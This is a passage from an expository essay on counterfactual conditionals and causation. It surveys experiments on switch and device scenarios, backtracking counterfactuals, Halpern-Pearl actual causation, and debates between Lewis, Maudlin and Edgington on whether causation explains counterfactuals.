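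Everyone also judged a false control sentence, "If switch A and switch B were both down, the light would be off". The researchers excluded 38 percent of the 2,299 native speakers of American English, mostly for getting this sentence wrong. That left 1,425 answers.

| Counterfactual | Answers | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A was down, the light would be off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
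| If B was down, the light would be off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If A or B was down, the light would be off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

The third and fourth sentences have equivalent antecedents and the same consequent, but about three times as many people accepted the third.

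When the researchers showed people a picture with both switches down, 81 percent agreed that switch A or switch B was down, so the results are not explained by people taking "A or B" to mean "only one of them". People could also understand the fourth sentence, since 85 percent judged it true when the wiring was changed so that the light was on only when both switches were up.

The results are a problem for Lewis's theory however we rank worlds. The closest world where the switches are not both up must be either a closest world where A is down or a closest world where B is down, so on his theory anyone who accepts the first two sentences should accept the fourth. Unlike most earlier objections to Lewis, this one does not depend on assumptions about which worlds are similar. It also applies to Stalnaker's theory, to Kratzer's and Veltman's, and to Kaufmann's causal version.

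Briggs's rule has the opposite problem. It correctly implies that the fourth sentence is not true, because one way to make its antecedent true is to put both switches down, which leaves the light on. But it also implies that the third sentence is not true, although most people accepted that sentence.

Ciardelli and colleagues explain the difference as follows. First, "A or B was down" introduces two separate suppositions, that A was down and that B was down, and the consequent has to hold under each, whereas "not both up" introduces only one supposition. Second, a supposition *calls into question* every fact that helps to make it false, and every fact that causally depends on one of those. By default, we keep all the other facts and apply the causal laws.

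If we suppose that A is down, we call into question A's position and the state of the light but keep B's position, so the light is off. If we suppose that the switches are not both up, we call both positions into question, so we have to consider every combination except both up. The light is off in some of these and on in others.

They present this as a noncircular definition of Goodman's cotenability. It is noncircular in the case of the light, since we can read the dependence from the wiring. But the rule as stated keeps all the causal laws, so it cannot handle a supposition about an effect, such as the light being off. For simple cases of that kind, they suggest discarding the law that determines the effect, as Pearl does.

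Their account also helps explain why many people called even the first sentence indeterminate. Only 53 percent of those who had already read the sentence about both switches being down judged it true that the light would be off if A was down, compared with 80 percent of those who read that sentence afterwards. After imagining both switches in new positions, some people may no longer have held the second switch fixed.

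### Is "if" or "not" responsible?

Schulz, in *The similarity approach strikes back* (2018), accepts the findings but attributes them to the word "not". She asked 51 English speakers about a hallway where switch A is down, switch B is up and the electricity is off. The test sentence said that the light would still be off if the power was on and the two switches were "not both up". The switches are already not both up, so the antecedent doesn't call their positions into question. Under Ciardelli and colleagues' rule, we therefore keep those positions fixed, which makes the sentence true. But 53 percent of participants judged it false and only 27 percent judged it true.

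On Schulz's account, "not both up" introduces three suppositions: that only A is down, that only B is down, and that both are down. The consequent has to hold under each. This gives the right answers in both experiments, and we can still use closeness to evaluate each supposition. However, her sample was small, and people may have looked for another meaning because it is odd to suppose something that is already true.

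Romoli and colleagues ran four further experiments with a simpler scenario. They reproduced the main effects but found that an explicit "not" affects judgments even in sentences without "or" or "and". People judged "if A was not up" differently from "if A was down". Schulz's rule does not predict this, since it gives one supposition for each antecedent. They propose that the suppositions "not" introduces depend partly on which question people think is under discussion. Their results are compatible with Lewis's logic.

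The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a simpler reason for caution. It sounds odd to say that the light would be off if A or B was down, but not if A and B were not both up. If the two conditionals differed in truth value, one might expect people to be able to say so.

So the experiments don't refute every theory based on closeness, but they do show that the truth value of a counterfactual can depend on the wording of its antecedent as well as on the conditions under which the antecedent is true. Neither Pearl's definition nor Lewis's original one takes wording into account.

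### Finding causes without interventions

Two proposals from 2025 use Lewis-style closeness to decide what caused a particular event, a task that researchers in artificial intelligence usually handle with interventions. In a standard example from Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw was the cause, although Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown.

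Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause solves this by letting us hold fixed a fact about what actually happened, here that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would have stayed whole. We can't do the same for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock did hit.

Halpern and Pass restate the definition of causation without mentioning equations. A caused B if both are true, A contains nothing superfluous, and for some true sentence C, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. We can use any theory of counterfactuals to evaluate that conditional. They prove that the new definition agrees with the old one for models without feedback, if we choose the permitted sentences C suitably. The new definition also applies when the cause is a disjunction or somebody's belief, and it lets us choose whether supposing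 A false may change earlier events.

The restriction on C is essential because, if C could be any true sentence, we could choose "A or not B". That sentence is true because A is true, and together with "not A" it implies "not B". Every truth would then be a cause of every other. Parry used the same construction against Goodman in 1957.

The two definitions can disagree under a tighter restriction, which allows C to contain only simple facts joined by "and". Suppose that Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. On the older definition, running away caused the explosion, because there is a code that would have prevented it. On the other definition, with this restriction, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. Halpern and Pass find the second answer more reasonable, but they prefer the older definition's answer if the code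 has only one digit.

In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) define each world as a set of facts and a list of causal rules. One world is at least as close to the actual world as another if it keeps all the actual rules and facts that the other keeps. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the list of rules.

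They prove that for models without feedback, this is enough to define actual causes. If Suzy had not thrown, and everyone's decisions had been the same, the bottle *might* have stayed whole, because in one of the closest worlds, contrary to the rule, Billy's rock still doesn't hit it. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle *would* still have shattered. The ranking replaces the search for facts to hold fixed. They also translate such questions into logical formulas that a computer can check without listing every possible world.

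The rules still contain the causal knowledge, but the ranking makes too little use of it for ordinary counterfactuals. In one of their examples, pressing a key makes a video-game character jump, and nobody is pressing it. We can conclude only that the character might jump if somebody pressed the key, because the closest worlds include one where the rule fails and the character stands still. To conclude that the character would jump, we have to add "the rule still holds" to the antecedent.

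## Reasoning backwards from a supposed effect to its causes

A homeowner whose burglar alarm is ringing might say, "If the alarm were silent now, nobody would have broken in." This is a *backtracking counterfactual*, in which we reason from a supposed event back to different earlier causes. Someone who imagines a burglar cutting the alarm's wire would reject it, because the burglar would still have broken in. They can agree about how alarms work and still disagree about the counterfactual, because they imagine different causes of the silence.

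### Three ways to have had fewer accidents

The same choice arises for the region where *d* was 10, *a* was 27 and *m* was 13. The errors there were *e*₁ = 0, *e*₂ = 2 and *e*₃ = 0.2. When we supposed earlier that *a* had been 17, we replaced the accident equation, so drinking stayed at 10.

If we keep the equation *a* = 5 + 2*d* + *e*₂, then *d* or *e*₂ has to change. If *e*₂ is still 2, then *d* must have been 5, so people would have been drinking half as much. If *d* is still 10, then *e*₂ must have been −8, perhaps because the roads were much less icy.

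In the original model, deaths are 9 in all three cases, because drinking affects them only through accidents. But suppose drinking also has the direct effect we considered earlier, so that *m* = 2 + 0.4*a* + 0.1*d* + *e*₃. The observed deaths then imply that *e*₃ was −0.8, and the cases differ:

| What would have been different | *d* | *e*₂ | *m*, original equation | *m*, with the direct effect |
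|---|---|---|---|---|
| the accident equation | 10 | no longer used | 9 | 9 |
| only drinking | 5 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 |
| only the other influences on accidents | 10 | −8 | 9 | 9 |

So whether we backtrack can affect what we conclude about the effects of a supposed event, as well as about its causes.

### Making the fewest changes without breaking a law

In 2005 the philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed a way to choose among the possibilities that obey all the causal laws. Grosu, Le and Ganea explain in *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world* that his method keeps as many as possible of the actual facts that the antecedent does not influence.

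For the farm and the firing squad, this gives the same answers as ranking every law above every fact. If the wheat had not grown in the good year, either the rain or the sowing would have been missing, but not both, because one change is enough. If rifleman A had not fired, the captain would not have signaled and the prisoner would have lived.

Counting changes works well for events that either happen or don't, but less well for quantities. In the road model, we can get 17 accidents by changing *e*₁ alone or *e*₂ alone, so the two possibilities tie. Changing both moderately counts as two changes and so ranks below either single change, even if a single large change would be much harder to believe.

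### Measuring the size of the changes

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, replace the count with a probability rule. For each actual combination of exogenous values, the rule gives the probability of every combination that might have held instead. Usually it makes the actual values the most likely. To judge a counterfactual, we

1. use what we observed and what we are supposing to update the probabilities of the actual and supposed exogenous values together;
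2. keep only the resulting probabilities for the supposed values;
3. put these into the unchanged equations.

Suppose the rule gives each error a normal distribution around its actual value, with the same spread. The most likely combination of changes is then the one with the smallest sum of squares. The actual errors were *e*₁ = 0 and *e*₂ = 2, and for *a* to be 17, 2*e*₁ + *e*₂ must equal −8. Lowering *e*₁ alone by 5 gives a squared change of 25, and lowering *e*₂ alone by 10 gives 100. The smallest sum is 16 + 4 = 20, from lowering *e*₁ by 4 and *e*₂ by 2, so the most likely value of *d* is 6.

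Drinking accounts for most of the change because each point of drinking adds two accidents. A modeler who thinks drinking habits are hard to change can give *e*₁ a smaller spread, which moves the answer toward *d* = 10. The rule may even use the ordinary probabilities of the errors, regardless of what happened in the region. Under our earlier assumptions about those probabilities, *d* would then average 8, as in a region we know nothing else about.

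The main objection to the method also concerns this flexibility. In *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025) object that different rules give different answers and that users have to choose a rule themselves. Their own method looks for a single alternative case in which both the observed and the exogenous values are close to the actual ones. It needs no probability rule, but users still have to decide how to measure closeness and how much weight to give each kind of value.

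Fatemi and colleagues also prove that if the observed values determine the exogenous values exactly, one of the backtracking solutions matches the result of an intervention. In the road model, this is the solution with *e*₂ = −8. We can therefore keep the equations without changing the earlier causes, as long as the equation for the antecedent's variable has an error term that can absorb the difference.

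Without such a term, there may be no solution. If a barometer's reading always equals the air pressure, no exogenous values can make the two differ, so we cannot suppose that they did without breaking a law. Tyrus Fisher suggested in 2017 that we should backtrack where we can and otherwise use as few interventions as possible. Von Kügelgen and his coauthors sketch a more general solution, which adds a switch to each equation. The equation works normally unless the switch is on, in which case the switch sets the variable to a chosen value. The probability rule can then cover the switches too.

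A more basic limitation is that backtracking counterfactuals cannot reveal the direction of causation. If a barometer's reading had been lower, the pressure would have been lower too, whether the pressure determines the reading, the reading determines the pressure, or something else sets both to the same value. Von Kügelgen and his coauthors prove that any two models with the same solution for every combination of exogenous values support the same backtracking counterfactuals. Someone who wants to know whether pushing the barometer's needle would change the weather therefore needs an interventional counterfactual.

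### When each reading makes sense

Lewis accepted that people sometimes backtrack, but he treated it as a special way of resolving the vagueness of counterfactuals and left it out of his standard analysis. Frank Jackson went further in 1977 and suggested, as Gallow reports, that the speaker in one example of backtracking had confused an indicative conditional with a counterfactual, and that the counterfactual was false. Gallow is more tolerant of backtracking and uses the term *causal counterfactuals* for those that hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not influence.

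Jackson's diagnosis doesn't fit every case. The engineers who investigated the Mars rover knew that the error had occurred, so they were not considering whether it had happened when they asked what would have been different without it.

Historians also have a reason to backtrack. The philosopher Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that their counterfactuals concern antecedents that could have come about through likely changes in earlier conditions, without a miracle. When we ask what would have happened if a cautious leader had declared war, for example, it matters what could have led the leader to do it. We may learn little about the politics of the time if we imagine that the leader's neurons simply fired at random.

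Anyone deciding what to do, however, has to ask what the action would change. Von Kügelgen and his coauthors give the example of a bank that uses a computer model to decide on loans. An applicant who is told to earn $5,000 more needs to know what would happen if they did, including any effect on their savings, which requires reasoning about an intervention. An applicant who wants to understand or contest the refusal may instead ask what kind of person, under the same causal laws, would have got the loan.

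James Woodward accepts both the backtracking and non-backtracking readings and says they have different truth conditions. This seems right, but it means a sentence beginning "if the alarm were silent" can be ambiguous even when we know every relevant fact. Speakers can make the backtracking reading clear by saying "it would have to be that nobody had broken in", or exclude it by adding "because somebody had cut the wire".

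### Do people keep generalizations or causes?

Rescher's four ranks put laws above particular facts. In *The Primacy of Generalities in Hypothetical Reasoning* (1972), Russell Revlis and John Hayes studied whether people do the same. They found that when a supposition conflicted with a generalization and a particular fact taken together, people tended to keep the generalization.

If people always did this, they would backtrack in the firing squad example, since they would keep the law that the riflemen obey the captain. But in 2005 Steven Sloman and David Lagnado found that most people did not backtrack about events with the same structure, in which A causes B and C, and B and C each cause D. They told people that D had occurred and asked what would have happened if B had not occurred. According to *Back on track*, by Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, about 80 percent said that D would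 still have occurred, and 79 percent said that A would still have occurred. When Sloman and Lagnado used concrete stories instead of letters, the figures were 78 and 81 percent.

So most people left the cause of B as it was, as Pearl's method requires. This differs from Revlis and Hayes's result, possibly because supposing B absent only requires one causal link to fail on one occasion and does not conflict with a generalization about many things, such as "copper conducts electricity".

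Sloman and Lagnado also found that, in a simpler device where A makes B operate, people left A unchanged if something had prevented B from operating, but not if somebody had observed that B wasn't operating. Small differences in wording between their experiments changed the answers considerably, so it is hard to say how people reason when the question mentions neither prevention nor observation.

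### Devices where people backtrack

Lance Rips reported four experiments with simple machines in 2010, three of them about backtracking. In one machine, which works like the farm, component C operates only if A and B both do, and C makes D operate. All four are operating, and the question is whether A would have operated if C had not.

Pearl's method gives the answer yes, because an intervention on C does not change A. Hiddleston's theory does not give that answer, because A might have been the component that was missing. About half the participants said yes. Rips concluded that neither theory correctly predicted people's judgments about backtracking. Participants' answers also depended on whether the causes worked separately or only together, and on whether they always had their effects.

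In 2013 Rips and Brian Edwards tested devices with the structure of the firing squad. When A always made B and C operate, almost everyone said that if B "had not operated", A would not have operated either. People gave this answer less often when the question said that B "had failed", which suggests a fault in B itself. They also gave it less often when A only "usually" made B operate, a rule that allows B to stay off while A operates.

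Gerstenberg and colleagues repeated the "had not operated" part of this experiment with 40 people recruited online. Each person answered 72 questions about eight devices, and the average answers correlated at 0.92 with those from the original experiment. For a device in which D needed both B and C and every link was certain, 24 people backtracked from B and only 8 answered as Pearl's method predicts.

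Gerstenberg and colleagues then tried to explain why this result was so different from Sloman and Lagnado's. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about D before A, whereas Rips and Edwards let people answer in any order, and most started with A. So in a second experiment, with 320 people, Gerstenberg and colleagues controlled the order of the questions. Each person saw one device, answered one question at a time and could not change earlier answers.

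For the device just described, 40 people answered in each order. The most common patterns of answers were:

| Question asked first | Backtracked throughout | Answered as Pearl's method predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Would A have operated? | 13 | 10 |
| Would D have operated? | 5 | 17 |

The others gave different combinations of answers. Neither Pearl's method nor Hiddleston's theory predicts any effect of order. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people work out only the part of the device they need to answer the question. Someone who starts with A has to think about why B did not operate, while someone who starts with D can follow the effects forward.

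### How much else people change

Even when people backtrack, they do not always make as few changes as Hiddleston's theory requires. Grosu and colleagues showed adults a box that lights up when certain colored blocks are on it. In one version, the light needs both a purple and a green block. Participants saw both blocks on the box and the light on. They then supposed that the light was off and chose the more likely of two pictures, one with the green block still on the box and one with no blocks.

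The researchers tested 46 people and analyzed the answers of the 36 who got every control question right. When participants supposed a change in a cause, they chose the picture without unnecessary changes 96.3 percent of the time. When they reasoned backward from the light and two blocks could affect it, they did no better than chance. If one of the blocks had no effect on the light, they generally left that block unchanged.

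Each person answered each of these questions only once, so we can't tell whether people were guessing or had firm preferences that differed from person to person. Either way, the result counts against Hiddleston's theory as a description of how most people backtrack. It also counts against Rescher's procedure, in which we would give up the purple block or the green one, but never both.

### A model that allows both kinds of reasoning

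In 2015, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed a model that distinguishes supposing that somebody *sets* a variable from supposing that somebody *observes* it. The model also lets some background conditions differ from what they actually were, by an amount that depends on a number between 0 and 1 called *stability*. When stability is 1, every exogenous variable keeps its actual value, and when it is 0, people ignore what happened and rely on ordinary probabilities.

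*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, explains the model with an example from Lucas and Kemp. Cooking bacon may set off a smoke detector, which may annoy the neighbors. Suppose all three happened today. If the detector had been silent, would anyone have cooked bacon?

On an ordinary day, the chance of bacon is 0.5, and the chance that bacon sets off the detector is about 0.67. Today there was certainly bacon, so its chance is 1. Because the detector went off, we also raise our estimate of the chance that conditions were right for bacon to trigger it to 0.91. With stability at one half, we average the ordinary and updated figures, which gives 0.75 for bacon and 0.79 for bacon setting off the detector.

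The detector could have been silent in two ways. There could have been bacon that did not set it off, which has a chance of 0.75 × 0.21 ≈ 0.16, or no bacon, which has a chance of 0.25. Other causes of smoke must also be absent, but this affects both cases equally. The chance that there would have been bacon is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.39. If somebody had removed the detector's battery instead, its silence would be no evidence about the bacon, and the chance would still be 0.75.

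Lucas and Kemp tested the model in six experiments of their own and on data from four experiments by Rips, and it matched people's judgments better than several alternatives. This success is partly due to an adjustable parameter that Pearl's and Hiddleston's theories lack. But the parameter has a clear meaning, and the model explains why people may expect some change in earlier conditions while still taking account of what actually happened.

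Rehder and colleagues tested the model again with 47 students, who learned about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C each usually cause D. The students judged what would have been likely if someone had observed different hormones in a particular mouse. For counterfactual questions, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average answers, but on average at only 0.64 with an individual student's answers.

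The students differed greatly in stability. The median was 0.26, so ordinary probabilities typically influenced their answers more than what had happened in the particular mouse. A few students kept close to the actual facts, while about a fifth barely distinguished the counterfactual questions from ordinary predictions. A new model, in which people start from the actual situation and imagine a limited number of alternatives, performed about as well as Lucas and Kemp's.

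Both models were also wrong about mice that had hormone C but not B. When the students supposed that C had been absent, they seemed to assume that B would still have been absent, whereas the models gave B a substantial chance of being present. C has no influence on B, so the students were holding fixed a fact that was causally independent of what they were supposing.

### Simon and Rescher's rule as a description and as a norm

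This last result, the 96.3 percent in the light-box experiment and Sloman and Lagnado's findings are all what we would expect if people followed Simon and Rescher's rule. But the rule does not describe people's reasoning in general. With the finer ranking from the farm example, it predicts that people will leave earlier causes unchanged, but most of Rips and Edwards's participants did not. If all laws rank above all facts, it predicts the backtracking in their experiment but not the answers Sloman and Lagnado collected.

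People may plausibly switch between the two rankings because of the wording or order of the questions, but then whatever prompts the switch would provide most of the explanation, and the rule does not cover that. Under the rule, we should also give up a fact only to avoid a contradiction, yet students with low stability and people who took both blocks off the box changed more than they had to.

As a norm, the rule must be judged by whether its predictions are correct. Suppose a technician has a device like the firing squad, where either B or C is enough to keep D running, and wants to know whether D would stop if she disconnected B. The finer ranking implies that D would keep running, and she can check this by disconnecting B. If most people predicted that D would stop, they would be wrong about the device, and their agreement would not be evidence against the rule.

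But most of the people who backtracked in these experiments were not making that mistake. They had been told only that B "had not operated", not that a technician had disconnected it. In a device where A always turns on B, the natural explanation is that A was off. Their answer is correct if the device was working normally. They would be wrong only if they used that answer to decide what disconnecting B would do, or if they combined the two readings, for example by saying that A would have been off while C would still have been on.

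The experiments bear more directly on theories of what counterfactuals mean in English, since meaning depends on how people use the words. A theory on which all backtracking counterfactuals are false has to explain why so many competent speakers accept them, and why they accept more after someone asks about the causes. Simon and Rescher can avoid this problem by limiting their claim to what we should conclude when we suppose something outside the system has interfered with it.

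## Whether causation explains counterfactuals or counterfactuals explain causation

Simon and Rescher start from a causal order and use it to decide which counterfactuals to accept. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) instead started from counterfactuals and used them to define what it is for one event to cause another. The two projects look incompatible, because if we had to know the causes before judging a counterfactual, and had to judge the counterfactual before identifying the causes, we could do neither.

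Lewis started from David Hume, who defined a cause in two ways in 1748. Hume first described a cause as an object followed by another, where objects like the second always follow objects like the first. He then added, as if it were the same idea, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Most of Hume's successors developed only the idea of regular succession. Lewis thought they had failed to distinguish causes from effects, side effects and backup causes that were never needed. Given the laws of nature and a working barometer, for example, a low reading and low pressure each guarantee the other, so an account based on regularities seems to make the reading a cause of the pressure.

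### Causation as a chain of dependence

Lewis first defines dependence between two distinct events, *c* and *e*. Event *e* depends causally on *c* if

- *e* would have occurred if *c* had occurred, and
- *e* would not have occurred if *c* had not occurred.

When both events actually occurred, the first condition holds automatically, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. We then have to check only the second.

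The events must be distinct because some counterfactuals hold for non-causal reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) points out that you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry", not a cause of it.

Lewis also had to exclude backtracking. If the pressure would have been higher had the barometer's reading been higher, his definition would make the reading a cause of the pressure. He replied that the barometer would have been faulty instead. A barometer is smaller and more delicate than the weather, so a world with a faulty barometer departs less from ours than a world with different weather. He admitted that some wordings favor the backtracking answer, but he needed only one legitimate interpretation on which the reading depends on the pressure but not the reverse.

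Lewis refused to require that causes come before their effects. That requirement would rule out backward causation by definition, and it still would not distinguish causes from side effects. A barometer's needle falls before a storm arrives but doesn't cause the storm.

On this account, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. If the first had not taken aim, the second would have shot the dictator, so the death does not depend on her taking aim. This is a case of *pre-emption*, in which one cause prevents another from producing the effect.

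Lewis looked for an event between the first assassin's taking aim and the dictator's death. While her bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already decided not to shoot, so if the bullet had not been there, the dictator would have lived. This assumes that we don't backtrack and suppose that she never took aim, since the second assassin would then have fired. The death depends on the bullet's flight, and the flight depends on her taking aim. Lewis therefore defined a cause as an event linked to its effect by a chain of such dependences.

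Chains of counterfactual dependence sometimes lead to odd results. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and could walk on only because of ducking, so the boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's walking on. Lewis accepted this result and thought it sounds wrong because we confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this boulder did.

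### Two rocks and one bottle

Chains of dependence don't help with the earlier example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would still have broken the bottle a moment later. The second assassin had given up before the bullet arrived, but Billy's rock could still break the bottle right up until Suzy's did. So no intermediate event links Suzy's throw to the shattering by a chain of dependence.

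We might say that the later shattering would have been a different event. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because it would make too many things causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of death.

In 2000 Lewis proposed that we compare small changes in the timing and manner of events. If Suzy had thrown a slightly lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered slightly differently, whereas a lighter rock from Billy would have made no difference. But Billy would have made a difference if he had thrown early enough to hit the bottle first, so Lewis needed to limit how large a change to consider.

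Halpern and Pearl's solution, as we saw, was to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Analyses based on structural equations can do this because they include the two possible hits as separate variables:

- Suzy's rock hits if and only if she throws it.
- Billy's rock hits if and only if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if and only if at least one rock hits.

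The table shows what these equations imply if a rock that nobody throws counts as a miss. The last two rows test each throw while holding fixed what the other rock did.

| Supposition | Suzy's rock | Billy's rock | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy does not throw | misses | hits | shatters |
| Suzy does not throw, and Billy's rock still does not hit | misses | misses | stays whole |
| Billy does not throw, and Suzy's rock still hits | hits | misses | shatters |

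A model with variables only for the throws and the shattering would not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Christopher Hitchcock, who developed one of these analyses, therefore required a model to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that structure is presumably causal, so the requirement is circular for anyone who, like Lewis, wants to define causation in noncausal terms. Lewis hoped to derive all causal facts from particular events and the laws that summarize them. Someone who accepts some causal facts from the start can still use the equations to work out others.

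### Knowing a cause without knowing what would have happened

Maudlin's *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* describes a world where Newton's laws hold and forces act only between particles less than an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a meter) apart. Particle P is at rest and later starts to move. In between, only one other particle, Q, comes that close to P. A particle at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, so the collision with Q must have set P in motion.

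Now suppose the area is full of devices that track Q and may launch a replacement if Q strays from its path. We don't know how many there are or how fast they react. We therefore no longer know whether P would have moved if Q had missed it, but we still know that Q made P move, because none of the devices launched anything.

Lewis dismissed such examples as too far-fetched to test a theory. Maudlin answers that the far-fetched part plays no role in our reasoning, since we would identify Q in the same way with or without the devices. A defender of Lewis could also look for a point on Q's path so late that no replacement could have arrived in time, but we don't know that such a point exists. If there were infinitely many devices, each faster than the last, there might be none.

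We do know that if Q had missed P *and* no device had launched a replacement, P would not have moved. We used this kind of counterfactual for Suzy. Maudlin objects that we have to recognize potential causes before we can decide to hold their inactivity fixed.

The argument is convincing about how we discover causes, but Lewis was defining what causation is. We might recognize a cause without working out the counterfactuals that make it one, just as we can recognize water without knowing its chemical composition. In *Understanding Counterfactuals and Causation*, Hoerl, McCormack and Beck make the related point that a counterfactual theory of causation need not describe how people think.

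There is some evidence against the claim that people reach causal judgments by considering counterfactuals. In a study by McCormack, Frosch and Burns, published in *Understanding Counterfactuals, Understanding Causation*, children aged five to seven used the timing of events to tell whether one thing affected another or both had a common cause. Yet their answers to questions about what would have happened after an intervention did not reliably fit the structure they had chosen. Other psychologists in the same volume argue that some elements of counterfactual reasoning develop only by the age of 10 or 12. A review of the volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that children may reason counterfactually without being aware of it. That is possible, but it makes the claim much harder to test.

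### Laws as a common source

Maudlin's other main example, about what causation consists in, is a world made up of a grid of squares, each empty or occupied by matter. Whether a square is occupied at the next moment depends on that square and its eight neighbors now. Nine squares can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and we toss a coin for each pattern to decide whether the center square will be occupied next.

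Of the 256 pairs of patterns that differ only in the bottom middle square, we should expect about 64 in which both patterns lead to an occupied center. In each of these pairs, one pattern has matter in the bottom middle square. Did that matter help cause the center to be occupied a moment later?

On Lewis's definition, the matter did not cause the center to be occupied, because the center would have been occupied anyway and no moment lies between the two states to allow a chain of dependence. But suppose the world has 512 separate laws, each connecting one whole pattern with its result. Then the matter belonged to the pattern that produced the result, and the pattern without it was only a backup that would have produced the same result. Everyone can agree about all the counterfactuals here and still disagree about the laws, and therefore about the cause.

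A defender of Lewis can insist that matter which makes no difference is not a cause, or can accept that the question has no definite answer. Either reply is easy to accept, because few people have firm opinions about such a world. The example is more useful for suggesting an alternative, that laws help determine both what causes what and which counterfactuals are true. Causation and counterfactuals would then be linked without either explaining the other.

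This alternative also explains why Suzy's case seems so easy. Many of the generalizations we rely on describe how a thing behaves when left alone and what makes it do something else. Bottles stay whole unless something hits or otherwise disturbs them, and only Suzy's rock hit this one, so we don't need to ask what Billy's rock would have done.

But Maudlin's laws generate later states from earlier ones, so they presuppose a direction of time, which Lewis was trying to explain. They also do not order the variables of an equilibrium model, which all have their values at the same time. We still need something like Simon's algorithm to order them.

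### The circle in the coin bet

In *Causation first*, Edgington (2011) argued that causation explains counterfactuals. Hoerl and colleagues explain her argument with a version of the coin bet in which a swindler may be able to influence the toss. As in the earlier version with a second toss, we have to know whether your bet would have affected the result before we can say whether you would have won.

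Suppose, then, that we ask whether your declining to bet helped cause the coin to land heads. Leaving chains aside, we reason as follows:

1. On Lewis's definition, the answer depends on whether the coin would still have landed heads if you had bet.
2. That depends on whether we keep the actual result of the toss when we suppose that you bet.
3. We may keep it only if your declining to bet did not help cause it.

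The third step returns us to the original question, much as Goodman's definition did with the match.

Lewis avoids this circle in his 1973 paper because he limits his analysis to deterministic laws. If your bet does not disturb the conditions that determine how the coin lands, such laws imply that it will land heads again, so we don't have to assume the result separately. But Lewis later extended his theory to chance events, where he can't avoid the circle this way.

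Paul Noordhof has defended a counterfactual theory of causation against Edgington's challenge. According to Loewenstein, he proposes that we keep the facts whose probability does not depend on the antecedent, so that the rule need not mention causes. Your bet does not change the probability of heads, so we keep the fact that the coin landed heads. Jonathan Schaffer objected that this rule keeps too many facts. Suppose that you bet on tails and lost. If you had bet on heads, your chance of losing would also have been one half, so we seem to have to keep your loss as well as the heads. Loewenstein reports that Noordhof has an answer, but that it relies on other disputed parts of his theory.

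Loewenstein herself doubts that you would have won. She argues that in everyday life we can safely assume that whatever we don't influence would have happened anyway, because most outcomes are nearly certain given their causes. A basketball shot, for instance, might have a 99.9 percent chance of going in. But if we replayed events from just before a truly random toss, the coin might land tails. If she is right, we don't need to know about causal independence to judge the counterfactual, and the circularity disappears.

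One of Edgington's examples, retold by Goodsell, shows a serious drawback of this view. Your rival had one chance in a million of winning a random lottery, and won. You could have scratched your nose shortly before the draw. On this view, if you had, your rival would almost certainly have lost.

Goodsell nevertheless argues that we can't rely on the usual verdict about the coin. Goodsell's example has infinitely many coins that cannot affect one another and that all happen to land heads. A pattern is normal if it contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. By the reasoning about the bet, any one coin would still have landed heads if the others had landed in a normal pattern.

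Adding a single coin can't make a pattern normal or stop it from being normal. "The others landed in a normal pattern" is therefore necessarily equivalent to "all the coins landed in a normal pattern". If we may substitute equivalent antecedents, it follows that each coin would have landed heads if all the coins had landed in a normal pattern. But a normal pattern has infinitely many tails, which is impossible if every coin lands heads.

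Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories both allow the exchange, so the argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep both their logic and the verdict about the coin. Briggs's theory doesn't allow the exchange, and the experiments with the two switches gave some reason to doubt that ordinary English does. Edgington's charge is therefore not proved, but anyone who rejects it must either accept strange claims about lotteries or find a substitute for causal independence that gives the same answers.

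### Counterfactuals as imagined experiments

If causation explains counterfactuals, we need another explanation of why people care so much about what would have happened. Boris Kment argued in 2010 that counterfactuals are a test for causes, not a definition of them. He compared the test to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. For example, a gardener grows two seedlings in the same soil and light, waters only one, and finds that only that one survives. Since the seedlings differed in nothing else that matters, the water must have helped keep it alive.

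A gardener with only one seedling can make the comparison in imagination. Kment assumes that causes, together with the laws, determine their effects. Suppose the seedling would have died without the water, given the same laws, soil and light. Then the laws, soil and light were not enough to determine that it would live, so the water must have helped determine it.

The counterfactual test fails for Suzy's throw because Billy's throw would have broken the bottle even without hers. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two cases which throw actually broke it. A theory that defines causes by such comparisons must be revised to handle this case, but someone who uses them only as evidence can look for other evidence.

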